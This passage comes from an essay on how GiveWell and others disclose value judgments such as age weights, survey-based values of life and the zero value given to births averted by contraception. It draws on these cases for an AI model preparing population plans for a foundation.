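| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |

The staff had valued adults' lives more than young children's, while the people surveyed did the reverse, which is a good argument for asking those affected. But GiveWell seriously doubted the numbers. Only about a third of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk. In a pilot, making the medicine thirty times as effective only about doubled what people would pay, so a question about a bigger reduction in risk would have produced a much lower value of life. And 38 per cent always chose to save a child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash.

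Some people in that last group may have been confused, but some told the interviewers that life is sacred and can't be compared with money, a view that can't be expressed on a numerical scale. GiveWell later had the survey repeated with better methods. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that time to think and stricter comprehension checks did not make answers more consistent in 2025. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused any trade between a child's life and cash. An assistant that asks for a critical level should expect some principals to reject the question, and it shouldn't record the refusal as a very high number.

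The survey in Kenya and Ghana could not separate deaths at very young ages, so in 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors which deaths they would rather prevent. GiveWell (2020) gave their answers 60 per cent of the weight in setting the values for different ages. Another 30 per cent went to years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the survey, and 10 per cent to one staff member whose weights were near the median. Most of the donors were men, and GiveWell says they have limited knowledge of the recipients' lives. GiveWell relied on their answers mainly because these seemed the most plausible and distinguished deaths in the first weeks from deaths at age one. The overall value of preventing a death relative to doubling consumption still came from the 2019 revision.

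GiveWell published the result but described it as unsatisfactory and explained why. It went further than EPA, which discusses its report's limitations at length but treats the population weighting as part of the method.

### Letting readers substitute their own values

GiveWell has also let readers who disagree with its weights calculate with different ones. In GiveWell's (2019) model, people could select an individual staff member's weights or enter their own in a column labelled "Anyone". In July 2025, *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* pointed donors to a separate tool for testing their values on GiveWell's top charities.

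The choice can change the ranking. In an example from GiveWell, one programme saves lives and is 10 times as cost-effective as handing out cash, while another raises incomes and is 6 times as cost-effective. If a reader doubles the value of consumption, both come out at 12. (The life-saving programme gains a little too, because healthier children earn more later.)

None of these write-ups includes a count of readers who have changed a weight. There may be few, since the small sample of donors preferred to defer and readers have to copy a workbook before they can use the tool. Under the July 2025 post, one reader asked for a simple calculator instead of "a complex Excel sheet", and a staff member explained which single cell to fill in. An assistant could make this much easier. The foundation's officer could ask, "What if extra lives count for half?" and get the new ranking within a minute,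 but would still need to know that the ranking depended on that weight.

### Stillbirths, newborns and people who are never born

GiveWell's weights come closest to the foundation's problem around the beginning of life.

| Outcome | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Contraception means that a person never exists | 0 |
| Preventing a stillbirth one month before birth | 33.4 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
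| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |

DALYs give no weight to a stillbirth but a great deal to a death soon after birth. GiveWell found the gradual rise in the donors' weights more plausible than a sudden jump at birth. The top row of the table reflects a separate decision with a longer history.

In 2016, the philosopher Michael Plant criticised GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. If parents who lose a child go on to have another, saving the first child may add little or nothing to the number of people who ever live. Someone with the total view should then value the nets less. GiveWell answered that it took no official position on population ethics, and disputed the size of the effect. In a study from Uttar Pradesh, India, each newborn death led to 0.37 to 0.52 additional births.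 Even if three-quarters of lost children were replaced, preventing the death of a five-year-old with 65 years left would add about 16 years of life. That is twice the 8 DALYs that the median GiveWell staff member assigned to a young child's death at the time.

That was a reasonable defence of the recommendation. It was less successful as disclosure, because staff had combined everything from parents' grief to replacement into those 8 DALYs, and the post's author wasn't sure what each person had considered. Readers who disagreed were told to edit four rows of a spreadsheet.

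By 2025, GiveWell was much clearer about its choice. It wanted to fund contraception in poorer countries, and *Valuing Contraception in GiveWell's Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (GiveWell, 2025) estimates that a year of contraception is worth about 0.7 units through better health, higher earnings, more resources for existing children and less worry. GiveWell gives no value to the lives that do not occur as a result. It states this in the summary, calls it "an important choice", and warns that if those lives were valued at about 20 per cent of existing ones, the programmes could do more harm than good. Readers can enter a different value in the model.

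GiveWell estimates that a year of contraception prevents about 0.05 births that the mother did not want at any time. Counting each prevented birth as a loss of about 14 units, a sixth of the weight on a newborn's death, would therefore cancel the 0.7 units of benefit. Anyone who holds the total view and expects those lives to be good would count the loss as far larger.

GiveWell's reasons for choosing zero mostly concern whose views it should follow. The experts it consulted disagreed with one another. Most of the staff and donors it spoke to were comfortable with zero, often out of respect for women's control over their own reproduction. Many people in the countries concerned want no more children, and their governments support family planning. GiveWell admits that none of this shows that people place no value on the missing lives, and that it has spoken to only a small share of its donors.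 It also considered giving those lives a fraction of full value to reflect moral uncertainty, a change that might well have ended the programme.

GiveWell makes a related but less prominent choice about family resources. When contraception prevents a birth, GiveWell counts the money and attention left for the other children, which make up nearly 30 per cent of the benefit. When a bed net saves a child, GiveWell doesn't subtract the resources that child will use. It explains that families describe the two situations very differently and that the subtraction would lower the value of life-saving programmes by less than 5 per cent. Both points are fair, but treating the two cases differently favours contraception.

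GiveWell's *MSI Reproductive Choices* describes a September 2025 grant for mobile clinics in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, which GiveWell expected to provide about 522,000 years of contraception that women would not otherwise have had. At 0.05 unwanted births prevented per year of contraception, the grant would prevent roughly 26,000 births. GiveWell's *Finding the Bottlenecks in Family Planning Access* (2026) puts its additional family planning grants at around $20 million and lists three questions that GiveWell particularly wants to answer: whether the supplies increase use, whether they reach clinics, and whether women make informed choices. These questions do not include how to value the lives of people who would otherwise have been born. GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026) still reports high uncertainty about how the value of contraception compares with that of preventing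 deaths or raising incomes.

I don't think this is a failure of candour, because surveys can answer the three listed questions but can't settle the fourth. Still, it shows how an assumption can become established even when it is disclosed. GiveWell said publicly that its choice could reverse the sign of the result, and a little over a year later a portfolio of grants relied on that choice.

### Drawing a map instead of recommending a route

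In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's work on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch compare researchers to map-makers and policymakers to navigators. They argue that researchers should lay out several policy paths that reflect different values, with the costs, side effects and risks of each, and leave the choice to the people with the authority to make it.

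Edenhofer and Kowarsch go further than computing one plan's score under several theories. They object to the common division of labour in which politicians set the goals and experts find the means, because people often learn how much they value a goal only when they see what reaching it would involve. A foundation officer might endorse "the greatest total wellbeing" and then reconsider on finding that 10 million residents would each lose 15 points. On their account, the process should work this way, with the officer free to revise the goal.

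The obvious objection is that whoever draws the map of the options also chooses which ones to include. The assistant that screened two hundred projects by income per person could map five plans that all lead to a population of 10 million, and its readers would think they had seen the full range. An assistant can reduce this risk by searching for the best plan under each weighting, rather than finding plans first and scoring them afterwards. It can also list the kinds of plan it left out and ask somebody who favours a larger population to suggest one. All of this takes more work, so a rough map of three or four plans in the first week is probably more useful than a detailed one at the end.

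Charitable donors have an advantage here because they can divide their money among several options. GiveWell has considered offering funds that exclude family planning to donors who object to it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool in which imaginary delegates who apply different moral weights divide a budget among four charities, one of which provides contraception. A region can't pursue populations of both 10 million and 14 million, but it can build the clinics that both plans need.

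### Public weights and private answers

Disclosure worked in these cases mainly because a few determined outsiders read the details. Anand and Hanson critiqued the age weights, Plant examined GiveWell's bed net estimate, and economists and philosophers questioned the ethical assumptions behind the carbon price. Ordinary users seem to have done much less of this checking.

Someone can catch a questionable weighting in a published figure even if most readers are inattentive. Suppose one reader in a thousand would notice it and object. If 5,000 people read the document, the chance that at least one objects is over 99 per cent. If the assistant's report goes to eight trustees, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The trustees have more at stake than casual readers and may be more careful, but if they miss the problem, nobody else will see the report and catch it.

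Public criticism is also slow. The burden of disease researchers kept their age weights for more than fifteen years, and GiveWell took about eight years after Plant's criticism to warn plainly about lives that do not occur. The foundation may approve its plan in a month. But the assistant has only one client to satisfy, so it can adopt the foundation's own weighting, if the foundation has one. GiveWell and EPA had to settle on common numbers because GiveWell pools money from donors who disagree and EPA needed figures that every regulator could use.

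The foundation could recover some of the outside scrutiny by publishing the weighting with the plan, so that residents and independent economists can object before building starts. GiveWell's warning about contraception is a better model for the wording than EPA's table, because GiveWell identifies the moral choice and roughly the point at which the answer changes. A similar warning for Plans A and B would take two sentences: "We count an added life as a benefit if its wellbeing is above zero. If you would set the threshold above 27.5, Plan A is the better choice."
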